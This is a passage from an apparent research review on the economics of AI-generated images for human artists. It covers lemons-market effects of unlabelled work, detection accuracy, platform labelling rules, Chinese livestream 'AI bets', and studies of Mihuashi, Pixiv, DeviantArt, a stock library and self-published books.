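A bidder in the exposure group has seen the imitations but cannot get one. If she bids less than the baseline group, the imitations have lowered the absolute value of the original, perhaps by making its look seem commonplace. If she bids more, the contrast effect has raised its value. A bidder in the substitute group has seen the same pictures but gets an imitation if she loses, so any further drop in her bid measures the effect of having a substitute. The gap between the substitute group and the other-style group shows how much of the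 illustrator's loss comes from imitation of her style, and how much she would lose anyway because of generators that don't imitate it.

If bids varied as much as they did in Newcastle, the researchers would need about 340 people in each group to detect a difference of 50p, or roughly 1,360 altogether, not many more than in the 2026 auction. Half the bidders should already follow the illustrator whose print is on sale, because imitations could easily wipe out other people's bids without affecting her followers' bids. The researchers should also invite people back a week later to bid on another of her prints, without showing them generated pictures. If the exposure group's bids had returned to the baseline by then, the imitations would have changed the comparison without changing the value of the original.

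## When buyers cannot tell who made a picture

Most experiments on human-made and generated pictures told people who had made each one, but an online shop may not. A seller can post unlabeled imitations at the price of human work. Once buyers suspect this, they may pay less for an artist's originals too, even if they all prefer human work.

### The market for lemons

*The Market for "Lemons"* (Akerlof, 1970) describes a used-car market in which owners know whether their cars are good or bad, but buyers don't. Good and bad cars therefore sell at the same price. That price is too low for owners of good cars, so they keep them, and most of the cars left on sale are bad ones, or "lemons".

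Unlabelled pictures can sell in the same way. Suppose a human-made picture is worth £100 to every buyer and a generated one £20, and half the pictures in an online shop are generated. A buyer who can't tell them apart is as likely to get one as the other, so she will pay at most £60. An artist who needs £70 to cover her time stops selling there. If every artist needs £70, only generated pictures remain, and the price falls to £20.

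Artists' costs differ, so artists would probably leave a real market in stages. Suppose the shop has 50 generated pictures and one picture each from 50 artists. To cover their costs, ten of the artists need £70 for a picture, ten need £60, ten need £55, ten need £50 and ten need £40.

| Human-made pictures | Generated pictures | Most a buyer will pay | Artists who leave next |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 50 | £60 | Those who need £70 |
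| 40 | 50 | £56 | Those who need £60 |
| 30 | 50 | £50 | Those who need £55 |
| 20 | 50 | £43 | Those who need £50 |
| 10 | 50 | £33 | Those who need £40 |
| 0 | 50 | £20 | None left |

The artists willing to sell for £40 could have stayed at the first price, but they leave because others left before them and the average picture got worse. Keeping the number of generated pictures at 50, as the table does, is also optimistic, since anyone who can get £60 for a picture that costs almost nothing to make has good reason to add more.

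Each buyer in this example would still pay £100 for a picture she knew a person had made, so the absolute value of that picture has not changed. Doubt also hurts artists by reducing what they can earn from buyers who would ignore a cheap substitute. A buyer with no use for imitations will pay the artist's full price if she can tell which pictures a person made, but doubt affects her more than anyone. If generated pictures are worth nothing to her, she will pay only £50 for an unlabelled picture from this shop.

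The two effects can add up. A buyer who can generate for free a picture she values at £20 will pay at most £80 for a picture she knows is human-made, and at most £40 for one she is unsure about.

Akerlof argued that dishonesty costs more than its victims lose. A buyer who pays £60 for a generated picture worth £20 to her loses £40, but the seller has her money. If an artist who needs £70 for a picture leaves the market, and a buyer would have paid £100 for it, together they lose a £30 gain that nobody else receives.

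### How well people can tell

Buyers' doubt about who made a picture matters more because people often cannot tell by looking whether it was generated. *But Can You Draw It Live?* (Shen, Carrera and colleagues, 2026) cites an online experiment in which 12,500 people around the world identified about 62% of images correctly, compared with the roughly 50% expected from guessing.

The largest test on art began in autumn 2024, when readers of the blog Astral Codex Ten looked at 50 pictures, 26 of them generated, and guessed which ones a human had made. In October 2026, Chen and colleagues analysed the answers of 11,123 people, who got 60.6% right on average. Those who called art their job or greatest passion got 66.9%, and those with the lowest opinion of AI art got 63.9%, so the buyers most likely to pay extra for human work were only slightly better at recognising it.

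The organiser had left out generated pictures with obvious flaws such as malformed hands, which made the test harder. But someone passing off imitations would also post only the best ones, and generators have improved a great deal since 2024, so today's buyers probably do no better than the people who took the test.

People in the test judged 63% of the human-made pictures to be human work, along with 42% of the generated ones. If buyers in the example shop judged pictures this well, a picture that looked human-made would have a 60% chance of being human-made, and a buyer would pay £68 for it. A picture that looked generated would sell for £51. The artist's own pictures would fall into both groups and sell for about £62 on average, only £2 more than if buyers couldn't tell at all.

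Software may identify generated pictures better than people do. Shen and colleagues cite a benchmark on which people misclassified 38.7% of images and the best detection program misclassified 13%. Some commission platforms in China already tag suspected pictures automatically. However, commissioners told Shen and colleagues that they had found pictures they suspected were generated in the platforms' featured rankings. They also acknowledged that some human-made pictures had been wrongly suspected because their styles resembled generated ones.

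### People think a human made the pictures they like

Chen and colleagues' main finding was that people were more likely to have judged a picture human-made if it was their favourite. After judging the pictures, 9,152 people named the one they liked best, and 76.6% of them had judged it human-made. Only 54.6% of the people who preferred something else had judged those same pictures human-made. The gap was still 22.1 percentage points after the researchers adjusted for how often each person answered "human" and how human each picture looked to everyone. It was almost the same for generated and human-made favourites.

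Even among people with the lowest opinion of AI art, 47% chose a generated picture as their favourite, and 80% of those who did believed a person had made it.

It is unclear whether people like a picture because they think a human made it, or think a human made it because they like it. People named their favourite last, so they may have chosen among pictures they had already decided were human-made. Chen and colleagues therefore reanalysed an experiment in which 230 people rated ten poems, each before guessing who wrote it. A poem rated one point higher out of seven was 11.5 percentage points more likely to be judged human-written, although the AI-written poems had higher ratings overall. This makes it more plausible that people treat enjoyment as a sign of a human maker. But the experiment doesn't prove it, because readers may have guessed the author before rating the poem.

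Buyers who pay extra for human-made pictures can end up paying it to sellers of generated ones. In the test, about half of the favourites that people believed to be human-made were in fact generated. If everyone had paid £20 extra for a favourite because they thought a person had made it, about half of that money would have gone to sellers of generated pictures. The test involved no purchases, so this only illustrates the risk. But a fan of an artist's style will probably like a good imitation of it, and so be inclined to believe it is genuine.

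A buyer who trusts that a picture is an artist's own work pays the full premium for it, even if it was generated. A buyer who knows how often she is wrong offers every seller a smaller premium, perhaps £10 instead of £20, so honest artists lose half of theirs.

### Asking sellers to say

Platforms can require sellers to declare how they made a picture. ArtStation is a portfolio site where many game artists show their work. Plunkett (2026), in *ArtStation Has New Owners*, estimates that 90 to 95% of the portfolios he linked to in over a decade of writing about game art were on the site. The company KitBash bought ArtStation in August 2026.

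ArtStation's first change under KitBash, in September, was mainly about AI training. It marked every project, old and new, as off limits to AI developers unless the artist chose otherwise. 80 Level's *ArtStation Will Block AI Crawlers From Scraping Artists' Work* reports that the company also admitted its existing AI label and filters had not stopped generated images from overwhelming the site, but the company did not ban them.

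New labelling rules followed in November. According to Creative Bloq's *Is ArtStation's new AI art policy good enough?*, artists must now declare each project as primarily generative, mixed, or entirely non-generative. Visitors don't see declared AI work unless they change a setting. They can also report pictures they suspect are AI-generated, and choose how many reports it takes to hide one.

Labels can work even if some sellers are dishonest. If 40 of the 50 sellers of generated pictures in the example shop declare them, the other 10 pictures remain unlabelled among the 50 human-made ones. A buyer will then pay about £87 for an unlabelled picture, so the artist who needs £70 stays. She would stay even if only 20 of the 50 sellers declared theirs.

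But when some sellers are honest, lying becomes more profitable for the rest. Passing off a generated picture brings in £60 when there are no labels and £87 when 40 sellers are honest. Labelling it honestly brings in £20 and, on a site like ArtStation, hides it from most visitors. A rule that depends on sellers' honesty therefore needs a penalty for lying. The marketplace Cubebrush hides products that sellers declare as containing AI, deletes undeclared ones when it finds them, and permanently bans stores that repeatedly mislabel their work. Another marketplace, Flipped Normals, does not allow generated content at all (Thacker, 2025).

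Penalties require somebody to identify the liars, and mistakes hurt honest artists. On ArtStation's "Strict" setting, a few reports are enough to hide a picture. In the blog test, people mistook 37% of the human-made pictures for generated ones. Users who file a report are presumably surer than people answering a quiz, but a popular picture has thousands of viewers, and only a few need to be wrong for it to be hidden. The artists most at risk are probably those whose styles are most often imitated, because their own pictures look like the generated ones viewers have learned to distrust.

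Labelling rules are harder to enforce for digital pictures than for objects. Creative Bloq's *Etsy's crackdown on AI slop is welcome* reports that in October 2026 Etsy began to require at least one unedited photo of the actual item in every listing. Sellers may still offer AI-generated art if they label it as such. A photo is good evidence that a crocheted toy exists, but it doesn't show who drew the picture on a print. Resold and mass-produced items had already weakened Etsy's promise of handmade goods before image generators arrived, according to *AI is just the newest threat to Etsy's handmade promise* (Sataua, 2026).

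### Drawing live to prove it

Chinese buyers of commissioned anime-style character art have devised their own test for AI use, called an AI duidu, or AI bet. An accuser challenges an artist to draw a new picture on a livestream. Each side usually stakes two to three times the price of the commission, and an intermediary holds the money. The accuser often reveals the subject only after the stream begins, which one intermediary said leaves "no time at all to use AI". Recognised artists and experienced buyers then vote on whether the artist used AI for the disputed picture, and the winner takes the money. In one case, 252 of 287 voters voted against the artist.

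Shen and colleagues interviewed 17 people who had taken part in these bets. Eleven had been accusers, five intermediaries and three accused artists. Accusers win most of the bets. One interviewee thought that only "maybe ten or twenty" artists had ever cleared themselves, and another suggested that artists whose work looks sound are rarely challenged. The interviews can't show how often voters are wrong, because none of the 17 described taking part in a bet that the artist won.

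The livestream tests whether an artist can draw, so it catches people who sell pictures well beyond their ability, including many who sell imitations of a style. It is much less effective against a skilled artist who used AI to save time, because she can reproduce the picture by hand. A hired stand-in, or a reference image kept out of the camera's view, can also defeat it.

An honest artist can still lose the bet. One accused artist, identified as P8, thought that finishing a drawing live would be enough and learned after losing that the rules were different. Another drew for four hours after a full day's work while viewers mocked her. Artists on these streams sometimes avoid correcting a line because the change might look suspicious. Refusing the bet can be taken as a confession. One accused artist reported the online abuse to the police, who opened a case. "People announce who won," she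 said, "but few ever speak of the psychological problems."

The bets replaced gentler kinds of proof. Artists suspected of using AI once published their layered working files or a video of the picture taking shape, but these became less convincing as AI made them easier to fake. Many artists still keep sketches and recordings in case somebody accuses them. Earlier surveys found that buyers like to see such evidence of effort, but keeping a record of every picture takes time. Invisible watermarks such as Google's SynthID can identify pictures from the companies that add them, but a picture without a watermark could have come from a person or from any model whose developer didn't add one.

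False accusations are common enough to worry people outside China. Foley (2026) reports in *"AI slop" has become a harmful insult hurled around with no evidence* that game developers complained in June 2026 that people call their work "AI slop" with no evidence. An accusation can also directly lower the value of an original, since people rate the same picture lower when they believe a machine made it. Shen and colleagues suggest that suspicion may discourage artists from experimenting, because voters treat a sudden change of style as a sign of AI. An artist who changes her style to escape imitators may therefore be suspected of using AI herself.

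Most of the people Shen and colleagues interviewed still valued the bets, mainly as a deterrent. The bets may well help buyers, who have few other ways to settle a dispute. They also restore some of the premium for artists who draw quickly and confidently in front of strangers. Artists who work slowly, revise heavily or don't know the community's rules gain much less and face more of the risk.

### Known names and new ones

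Akerlof's remedies included guarantees and brand names. A guarantee moves the risk from buyer to seller, as the stake in a drawing bet does. It costs an honest artist little only if whoever settles disputes rarely mistakes her work for a machine's. A brand name lets disappointed buyers punish the seller by not buying again.

An artist's account works like a brand name. A subscriber who has followed an illustrator for years, seen her sketches and spoken to her has little reason to doubt the next picture, so he will pay the full premium even without a label. This protects the artist only while nobody else can pose as her. Slashdot's *Artists Are Quitting Facebook and Instagram* (2026), quoting CNN, reports that the British watercolour artist Matty Burnham found a Pinterest account impersonating him.

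The risk of a bad reputation deters sellers less when they can start over with a new account. "If he can open one new account he can open five," one accused artist said of people who lose a bet. Buyers therefore have reason to distrust all new accounts, including those of honest beginners.

Beginners can earn trust by selling cheaply at first, but they lose more money doing so when more of the pictures on sale are generated. Suppose buyers trust an artist after ten sales, and a beginner needs £70 a picture to break even. If half the pictures in a shop are generated, buyers will pay £60 for an unlabelled one, and she loses £100 on her first ten sales. If nine-tenths are generated, buyers will pay only £28, and she loses £420. An artist who already had a following when image generators appeared avoids this loss.

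## What happened to prices, sales and attention when image generators arrived

Markets for pictures received a sudden supply of generated work in late 2022. Economists have since closely studied four of them: a Chinese site for commissioned art, a library of stock images, and the art-sharing sites Pixiv and DeviantArt. Total sales rose in the two where researchers could count them. Artists who did not use AI mostly fared worse, though in different ways.

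### Cheaper commissions and more of them

NovelAI, a subscription service for writing stories with AI, added a generator of anime-style pictures on 3 October 2022. Three days later, hackers leaked the model, and anyone could run it for free. Zhang, Yuan and Xiong (2023), in *The Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Market Equilibrium*, used the leak to study Mihuashi, a leading Chinese site for commissioned art. A buyer posts an order with a description and a price range, artists offer to take it, and the buyer chooses one. China had no image generator of its own before the leak, and few people there could use or pay for foreign ones.

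Demand for anime art on Mihuashi might have changed even without the leak, for instance when a new school term began, so the researchers used difference-in-differences, which compares the change in an affected group with the change in a similar unaffected group. Their affected group was *tachie*, full-length standing portraits of characters, which NovelAI's model was good at drawing. Their comparison group was wallpapers, which they thought the model could not yet make well.

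Suppose portraits cost 1,000 yuan on average before the leak and 500 yuan after it, while wallpapers went from 800 to 900. The price of portraits fell by 500 yuan but would have risen by 100 if it had followed the price of wallpapers, so the estimated effect of the leak is minus 600 yuan. This estimate is right only if the two prices would have changed by the same amount without the leak. Nobody can observe that, so researchers check whether the prices moved together before the leak, as they did for portraits and wallpapers.

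The researchers analyzed 197,068 orders placed between January 2022 and February 2023 and concluded that the leak lowered the average price by 64%, raised the number of orders by 121% and raised revenue by 56%. These figures cannot all be right, because 121% more orders at 64% lower prices would reduce revenue by 20%. The researchers had estimated the changes in logarithms and read the results as percentages, which is roughly accurate only for small changes. Converted properly, the estimates give a 47% fall in price, a 235% rise in orders and a 76% rise in revenue.

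Most of the new orders were for pictures for private use only. Relative to wallpapers, these personal orders increased about nineteenfold, evidently from a low base, and their average price fell by 63%. Commercial orders, which allow business use, rose by 48%, and their price fell by only 9%.

This makes the fall in the average price hard to interpret. Suppose a market had 100 orders at 1,000 yuan each and then gained 235 new ones at an average of 325 yuan. The average price would fall by 47% and revenue would rise by 76%, as they did on Mihuashi, even though the first 100 buyers still paid 1,000 yuan each. The small fall in commercial prices suggests that something like this happened among business clients. Among private buyers, some who would have paid the old price probably paid less, but the study cannot separate them from newcomers with smaller jobs.

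Artists who had registered before the leak completed 97% of the orders that came after it. Zhang and colleagues take this as evidence that newcomers with generators had not displaced human artists. But artists who registered earlier could also download the leaked model, and the data do not record how an artist made a picture. The researchers suggest that artists may have met some of the new demand by lightly modifying generated pictures.

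Higher revenue also doesn't necessarily mean better pay for the work. By these figures, artists as a group completed more than three times as many jobs as before for less than twice the money, so their hourly pay rose only if each job took much less time. A Chinese digital painter who had become far more productive with AI said in *Tracing Generative AI in Digital Art* (2025), "I can make three per day, but my salary has barely changed."

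Another weakness of the study is that its "price" is the bottom of the range the buyer posted, not what the buyer paid, and only about a third of the orders led to a completed picture. The result does hold for completed orders alone, where the price fell by 39% and revenue nearly doubled. A more serious worry is that the study compares one affected category with only one unaffected one, so anything else that happened to character portraits that winter, such as the release of a popular game, would look like an effect of the leak. The reported margin of error on the fall in price is implausibly small, at about two trillionths of a yuan, which is a sign that the usual calculation breaks down with only two categories.

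### A stock library that let generated pictures in

The platform that Goldberg and Lam studied licenses nearly half a billion images and videos to businesses, bloggers and journalists, who pay a monthly subscription for a set number. Artists get a third of the price of each use, or $1 an image on a $30 plan for ten images. The platform charges the same for almost every picture, so artists could not cut their prices when cheap competition arrived. The study therefore cannot show an effect on prices, and any harm had to appear in sales.

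In December 2022 the platform announced that it would accept generated images if sellers labelled them, and the policy took effect about six months later. The platform did not allow generated images of real brands because of copyright concerns. Goldberg and Lam could therefore compare more than 1,400 ordinary search terms, such as "tennis ball", with 395 brand names, such as Starbucks, on the same site.

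Their 2025 paper reported that total sales rose by 39% and that the number of artists uploading human-made images fell by about 23%. Goldberg gave updated figures in the abstract of a May 2026 talk, listed in the Ryan Institute's *AI & Innovation Speaker Series* (2026). In the newer figures, total sales rose by 82%, sales of human-made images fell by 28%, the number of active artists making them fell by 29%, and the number of new human-made images fell by 15%.

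If the market sold 100 pictures before the change, all human-made, it sold 182 afterwards, of which 72 were human-made and 110 generated. About a quarter of the generated pictures sold replaced human-made ones, and the rest were extra sales. These proportions are approximate because the calculation treats averages over many search terms as if they described one market. But artists who did not use AI evidently got none of the growth.

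Sales of human-made pictures fell by almost the same proportion as the number of artists making them, so average sales per artist hardly changed. The artists who stayed may still have lost many sales, because those who left may have been selling less than average. The average quality of human-made pictures rose slightly, which the researchers take as a sign that weaker artists had left. If the 29 of every 100 artists who stopped had made only 10 of every 100 sales, the other 71 went from 90 sales to 72, a loss of a fifth.

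Goldberg saw some merit in this kind of sorting. "The good ones stay and the bad ones leave," he told Waikar (2025) in *When AI-Generated Art Enters the Market, Consumers Win — and Artists Lose*, adding that competition is supposed to have this effect. But some of those who "left" had switched to generators and may have shared in the growth.

Much of the fall in the number of artists uploading human-made pictures came before generated pictures went on sale. In the 2025 version, that number had fallen by 16% during the six months between the announcement and the new policy, compared with 22% afterwards. Artists may have left in anger or because they expected lower sales, and the comparison cannot rule out that some buyers had started generating pictures elsewhere.

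The number of new human-made pictures fell by about 17% for search terms dominated by people and by 23% for others. The fall may have been smaller for people because sellers need a signed release from the model, which is awkward for a generated person who may resemble a real one. Small niche subjects were most at risk of being taken over almost entirely by generated pictures. According to the 2026 abstract, generated images cluster in a narrow range of looks, and human artists have responded by moving into niches away from them.

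The researchers could see only whether an image had ever sold, not how often, so they may have missed a fall in repeat sales of an artist's most popular work. Brand names are also an imperfect comparison group. Before the change, 82% of new branded pictures sold, compared with 24% of the others. An artist who switched from photographing tennis balls to photographing coffee shops would also lower one group's figures and raise the other's, which exaggerates the gap between them. Goldberg and Lam tried other ways of matching the two groups and got broadly similar results.

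### Fewer uploads and fewer bookmarks on Pixiv

Most pictures on Pixiv are free to view, so artists there compete for viewers before they compete for money. Kim and colleagues studied the launch of the same NovelAI generator that reached China through the leak. They compared illustrators with comic artists, who were less exposed because the generator could not keep a character's hair and clothes the same from panel to panel. In November 2022, about 22% of new illustrations and 4% of new comics were generated.

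The researchers collected every post on the site and analysed about 10.5 million of them, from April 2021 to March 2023. They followed roughly 675,000 illustrators and 60,000 comic artists who had posted before the launch. Fewer than 0.5% of these artists switched to AI. Newcomers posted most of the generated pictures, averaging 15 a month each, while an established illustrator posted between one and two.

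Illustrators cut their uploads by 10.1% relative to comic artists. The fall was 14.3% for commercial illustrators, who usually linked their posts to a shop or a paid subscription, and 9.4% for the rest. The larger fall among commercial illustrators is less certain than the average fall, and is partly due to commercial comic artists, their comparison group, posting more after the launch. The most prolific 1% of illustrators cut back by about 15%, while the less prolific half posted about 7% more. The researchers tentatively suggest that some of this less prolific half used generators for sketches or finishing touches.

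Viewers also paid less attention to each picture. Pixiv users can bookmark a picture they like, which saves it to a personal collection, and the site records the date. Human-made illustrations received 28% to 32% fewer bookmarks per post than they would have if they had kept pace with comics.

Bookmarks per post fell most for series with many generated pictures relative to their earlier output. Much of Pixiv is fan art about particular games and series, and for each one the researchers divided the monthly number of generated illustrations after the launch by the monthly number of all illustrations before it. A series with 1,000 illustrations a month before the launch and 300 generated ones a month afterwards would score 0.3. The game *Genshin Impact* had one of the highest scores, while the manga *Jujutsu Kaisen* had almost no generated pictures. The researchers estimated that a series scoring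 0.3 lost about 30% more bookmarks per post than a series scoring zero. It lost only about 4% more uploads, a difference that could be due to chance.

Some illustrators tried to avoid competing with generated pictures. The 15% whose usual tags attracted the most generated pictures cut their use of such tags from about 20% of the time to about 18%. Illustrators who drew the most crowded series spread their work over more series.

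Kim and colleagues acknowledge that they could not see what artists earned. An illustrator who posts less may be discouraged, or may be busy with paid commissions. Their data also end six months after the launch. Viewers who grew tired of generated illustrations and started reading comics would raise bookmarks in the comparison group while lowering them in the affected one, so the figures probably overstate the loss somewhat. But the measured loss was greatest in the most crowded series, which would be hard to explain if attention had not really fallen.

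### How free pictures take attention

Viewers have limited time. Suppose 100 new illustrations appear on a site each day and viewers open them 10,000 times in all, an average of 100 times each. Then 28 generated pictures a day are added, about 22% of the new total. If viewers spend no more time on the site than before, each picture is now opened about 78 times on average.

Generated pictures can reduce the number of subscribers an artist gains even if nobody buys or likes them. A viewer who opens a generated picture, finds it dull and closes it has still spent time on it. If one viewing in a thousand leads to a subscription, an illustrator whose pictures used to be opened 30,000 times a month gained 30 subscribers a month. Her pictures are now opened about 23,000 times, so she gains about 23, although they are as good as before and the people who see them think as well of them. In effect,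 viewers spend time instead of money on free pictures, and the rule for substitutes applies to both.

Pixiv illustrations and comics received about 46% of their bookmarks within a month of appearing. If a site lists new pictures first, a newcomer who posts many generated images pushes other people's work down the page in the weeks when it would have found much of its audience.

However, simple crowding does not explain the whole loss on Pixiv. It would cause a fall of at most about 22%, and less once human artists post less, but the measured fall was around 30%. Generated pictures may have drawn extra attention because they were new, or viewers may have spent less time on illustrations altogether. The switch to comics would also widen the gap.

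A similar problem appeared among the stock library's paying customers. The average quality of new human-made pictures rose after the policy change, but the quality of those that customers bought did not detectably improve. Goldberg and Lam think the flood of generated images made the better human work harder to find. The evidence is weak because they measured quality by a computer's prediction of what would sell, but it fits with the fall in the share of new human-made pictures that sold.

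A platform can reduce this kind of harm without stopping anyone from generating pictures. In May 2023 Pixiv restricted large-scale uploads and changed how viewers could filter out generated work, so Kim and colleagues used data only through March. They suggest separate pages for human-made work.

### Withholding work on DeviantArt

DeviantArt launched its own generator, DreamUp, on 11 November 2022, and by default it treated every artwork on the site as training material. Artists protested, and two days later the site reversed the default. *Hiding From Generative AI* (Lin, 2024) compared 4,388 digital artists with 559 makers of jewellery, dolls, woodwork and other crafts. Nobody in either group used AI, and the site had featured work by all of them before 2021.

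Relative to the craft makers, the digital artists published 21% fewer works a month up to the end of 2023, though the true fall could plausibly be anywhere from 6% to 34%. A different statistical method gave a fall of 12%, which could be due to chance. Artists who deleted their accounts in protest are missing from the data, which would make the measured fall too small. But the artists in the data had all been successful enough for the site to feature them, and on Pixiv the busiest artists cut back most, so an ordinary digital artist probably reacted less strongly than Lin's artists did.

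Lin also found that the artists had not stopped working. Of the artists in the study, 1,467 also had professional Instagram accounts. The digital artists among them published 24% fewer works on DeviantArt than the craft makers did, but there was no clear change on Instagram. Economists often measure crowding out, a fall in human-made work caused by generated work, by counting uploads to one site. The Instagram figures are a good reason to be careful with such counts, including the ones from Pixiv, because an artist can leave a site and keep working.

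Lin attributes the fall to anger over training and fear of future imitation, and doubts that lost attention caused it. Views and downloads of each work did not measurably change. This evidence is weaker than it seems, because the estimate for "favourites", DeviantArt's equivalent of bookmarks, is compatible with anything from a 21% fall to a 12% rise. The Pixiv loss could be as small as 18%, so the two studies do not necessarily contradict each other. Most of Lin's artists also have thousands of followers, and such artists may keep their viewers when lesser-known artists lose theirs.

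Lin describes two other cases that support the idea that distrust matters. Research by Huang, Fu and Ghose found that artists on LOFTER, a Chinese site, published 40% to 50% fewer works after it introduced a generator, and did not return to their old rate after it removed the generator. Competition from that generator could not explain why they kept publishing less once it was gone, although they could still have feared other generators. In the second case, photographers uploaded 40% less to a stock-image site after it released a set of pictures, including theirs, for AI research.

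One of Lin's smaller results bears more directly on what originals are worth. Some DeviantArt artists charge for high-resolution downloads, and Lin tracked the prices of 4,591 such works by 252 artists. Lin estimates that prices rose 9%. That rise could be chance, but a fall of more than about 5% is unlikely. These are asking prices, and they leave out artists who stopped selling downloads.

The other result concerns how often people who saw a work marked it as a favourite. Before DreamUp, about 2.4% of views led to a favourite. Afterwards, the share for digital artists fell by about a twentieth relative to the craft makers, a change that could easily be due to chance. If generated pictures had made digital art seem commonplace, people who saw it should have liked it less often. The test is crude because DeviantArt can count a view when somebody only scrolls past. But it comes closer than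 any other result in the four studies to measuring the absolute value of originals, and it shows no clear loss.

### Why revenue rose in China while illustrators in Japan posted less

The findings from Mihuashi and Pixiv seem to conflict, since both concern the NovelAI generator in the months after October 2022.

| Market | Affected work | Comparison group | Whole market | Human-made work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
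| Mihuashi | Character portraits | Wallpapers | Average price −47%, orders +235%, revenue +76% | Not recorded separately |
| Stock library | Unbranded images | Branded images | Sales +82% | Sales −28%, active artists −29% |
| Pixiv | Illustrations | Comics | Not estimated | Uploads −10%, bookmarks per post −28% to −32% |
| DeviantArt | Digital art | Handmade crafts | Not estimated | Uploads −21%, no clear change in download prices |

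The most important difference is whose work the researchers counted. Zhang and colleagues counted every order on Mihuashi, whether or not the artist used AI. Kim and colleagues looked at established artists, almost none of whom used AI. The stock library is the only market where researchers counted both the total and the human-made part, and there the total rose while the human-made part shrank. Something similar may have happened on Mihuashi, with some artists using the leaked model to meet the new demand and others losing orders, but the Mihuashi figures can't confirm this or rule it out.

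The two sites also sell different things. In 2022, someone who wanted a portrait of her own invented character could rarely get it right with a generator alone. A cheap generated draft might lead her to hire an artist to fix it, so the generator and the artist were partly complements. Someone browsing Pixiv for pictures of a favourite character wants any good picture, so generated images compete directly with illustrators' work.

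A single artist could appear in both results. If cheap commissions kept her busy, she would earn more and post fewer free pictures. That might partly explain why there were fewer uploads on Pixiv, but not why each picture she did post received fewer bookmarks.

Evidence from other freelance markets suggests that the growth on Mihuashi was unusual. *When AI Agents Compete for Jobs* (2025) reviews research on online work and reports that Hui and colleagues found lower employment and earnings among freelancers in artistic jobs after image generators appeared, even among the most skilled. It also mentions a 17% drop in job posts for creating images. The clients who stopped posting may have needed only an ordinary picture that a generator could supply.

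Professional artists describe their own experience similarly. *How Professional Visual Artists are Negotiating Generative AI in the Workplace* (Jiang, Taylor and Agnew, 2026) surveyed 378 of them, who reported overwhelmingly negative effects, including more stress and fewer jobs. Most strongly opposed using generative AI, so they may have blamed it for losses that had other causes. But because the researchers verified that the respondents were working professionals, the survey is better evidence about jobs than a poll of the general public would be.

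### Old generators and newer data

The data in the four studies come mostly from 2022 and 2023, when generators drew malformed hands and could not keep a character consistent. Comics were a useful comparison group on Pixiv because the generator was bad at them, and wallpapers were useful on Mihuashi for the same reason. Current models keep characters more consistent between pictures, so comic artists are now exposed too. A repeat of the Pixiv study today would compare two affected groups, and could find a small difference between them even if both had lost a great deal.

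Some effects may also have reversed as generators improved. If part of the boom on Mihuashi came from people paying artists to repair generated pictures, that part would shrink as the pictures needed less repair. If it came from artists working faster, it could have continued at lower prices. Five months of orders are not enough to determine which explanation is right.

The newest sales data are for books. *Generative AI floods and dilutes the market for books* (2026) used AI-detection software on the full text of 14,419 self-published novels on Amazon and matched them with daily sales records from 2023 to June 2026. The number of books with sales in a given quarter grew 19.2-fold, while quarterly revenue grew only 8.9-fold. Revenue per selling book therefore fell by about 54%. Books with more than 25% detected AI text made up a smaller share of sales than of titles, but their shares of sales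 and of top rankings were growing.

Losses for books without AI text were largest in genres with a lot of AI writing, especially where many titles were in Kindle Unlimited, Amazon's reading subscription. Subscribers pay a monthly fee and nothing extra per book, so books compete for their time, much as free pictures on Pixiv compete for attention. But a novel takes hours to read and a picture takes seconds to look at, so one generated book can displace far more of a rival's audience than one generated picture can. Revenue per book also fell overall, but there is no comparison group for that fall, and some of it would have happened anyway if more people had simply started publishing. The pattern across genres is better evidence that AI writing contributed.

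The Amazon data show that the pattern seen in the stock library, where the market grew while people working without AI lost share, can last for years. The image studies were too short to establish this. Over the three years of Amazon data, the average selling book earned less even though total revenue rose.

### Exposure to a genre is not imitation of an artist

All four image studies measured exposure by the kind of picture an artist makes, not by how much people imitated her style. An illustrator who drew *Genshin Impact* characters counted as heavily exposed even if nobody had imitated her, and one with thousands of imitators would count as lightly exposed if she drew characters that few other people drew.

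The estimates therefore show the average effect of generated pictures on artists in general. How much more an artist loses when people imitate her own style depends on how strongly her buyers prefer that style, as in the example of the 100 buyers. None of the four studies measured that preference.

On Pixiv, artists lost the most viewers where generated pictures showed the same characters as theirs, so closeness matters, at least for subjects. Closeness of style probably makes a further difference. But Kim and colleagues had only the tags, dates and bookmarks of those 10.5 million posts. Pixiv does not let researchers collect the pictures, so they could not check whether any generated picture looked like a particular artist's work.

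## What happens to the artist whose name is used

If including an artist's name in a prompt makes the generated pictures more attractive, other people benefit from her name and pay her nothing. Other artists in her genre may not have this problem. This use of her name could also bring her new admirers. Researchers have barely studied individual artists, and their best evidence is about how much buyers like the imitations, not demand for the originals.

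### What a name adds to a generated picture

Wang, Bell and colleagues (2023), in *Generative AI and Artists*, analysed about 1.5 million different Stable Diffusion prompts and found an artist's name in 45.7% of them. Fifty artists accounted for more than half of the prompts that named an artist, and Greg Rutkowski was named most often. Su and colleagues found artists' names in about a quarter of the Midjourney prompts they sampled.

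The researchers then took 50,000 prompts that named nobody and generated two pictures from each, one with the original prompt and one with a popular artist's name added. Paid workers chose between the pictures in 5,000 pairs, and the researchers trained software on these choices to predict the rest. It predicted that people would choose the picture with the name about 50.9% of the time, barely above chance. But the researchers had assigned the artists at random. For example, they added the illustrator James Jean's name to a prompt for a photo of a rocket launch. Users who pick an artist to suit the subject probably gain more.

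Naming an artist in the prompt made a clearer difference when people imagined shopping. In one experiment, 200 people chose among T-shirts priced from $9.99 to $19.99, or chose none. The shirts showed the television painter Bob Ross, the fictional sweet-maker Willy Wonka or a character from an advertising campaign. The prompt for each picture either named one of four artists or specified no style.

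| Artist in the prompt | Change in what people would pay for the shirt |
|---|---|
| Alphonse Mucha | +$7.52 |
| Ansel Adams | +$3.44 |
| Shinichirō Watanabe | +$2.12 |
| Frida Kahlo | −$2.71 |

Only the gains for Mucha and Adams are clearly different from zero. Mucha's gain is about half the price of a typical shirt in the experiment.

In the other experiment, 168 people chose between prints for their walls, priced from $14.99 to $49.99. The researchers started from prompts whose pictures had already done well as home decor, so an artist's style had to improve on good pictures. Across ten artists, the style raised what people would pay by $4.67 on average, but the figure for individual shoppers ranged from about minus $10 to $20.

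Nobody in either experiment spent any money, so the dollar figures may be too high. They still suggest that a well-chosen name has commercial value, and that this value hurts the artist. If a shopper wants only one picture and the name makes an imitation worth $4.67 more to her, the most she will pay for the artist's own print falls by $4.67.

### Who collects the value

If only one company could use Mucha's style, it could charge up to $7.52 more for the shirt. But anyone can type his name into a prompt, so sellers would undercut each other until buyers kept most of that extra money. Either way, none of it goes to the artist or the artist's heirs.

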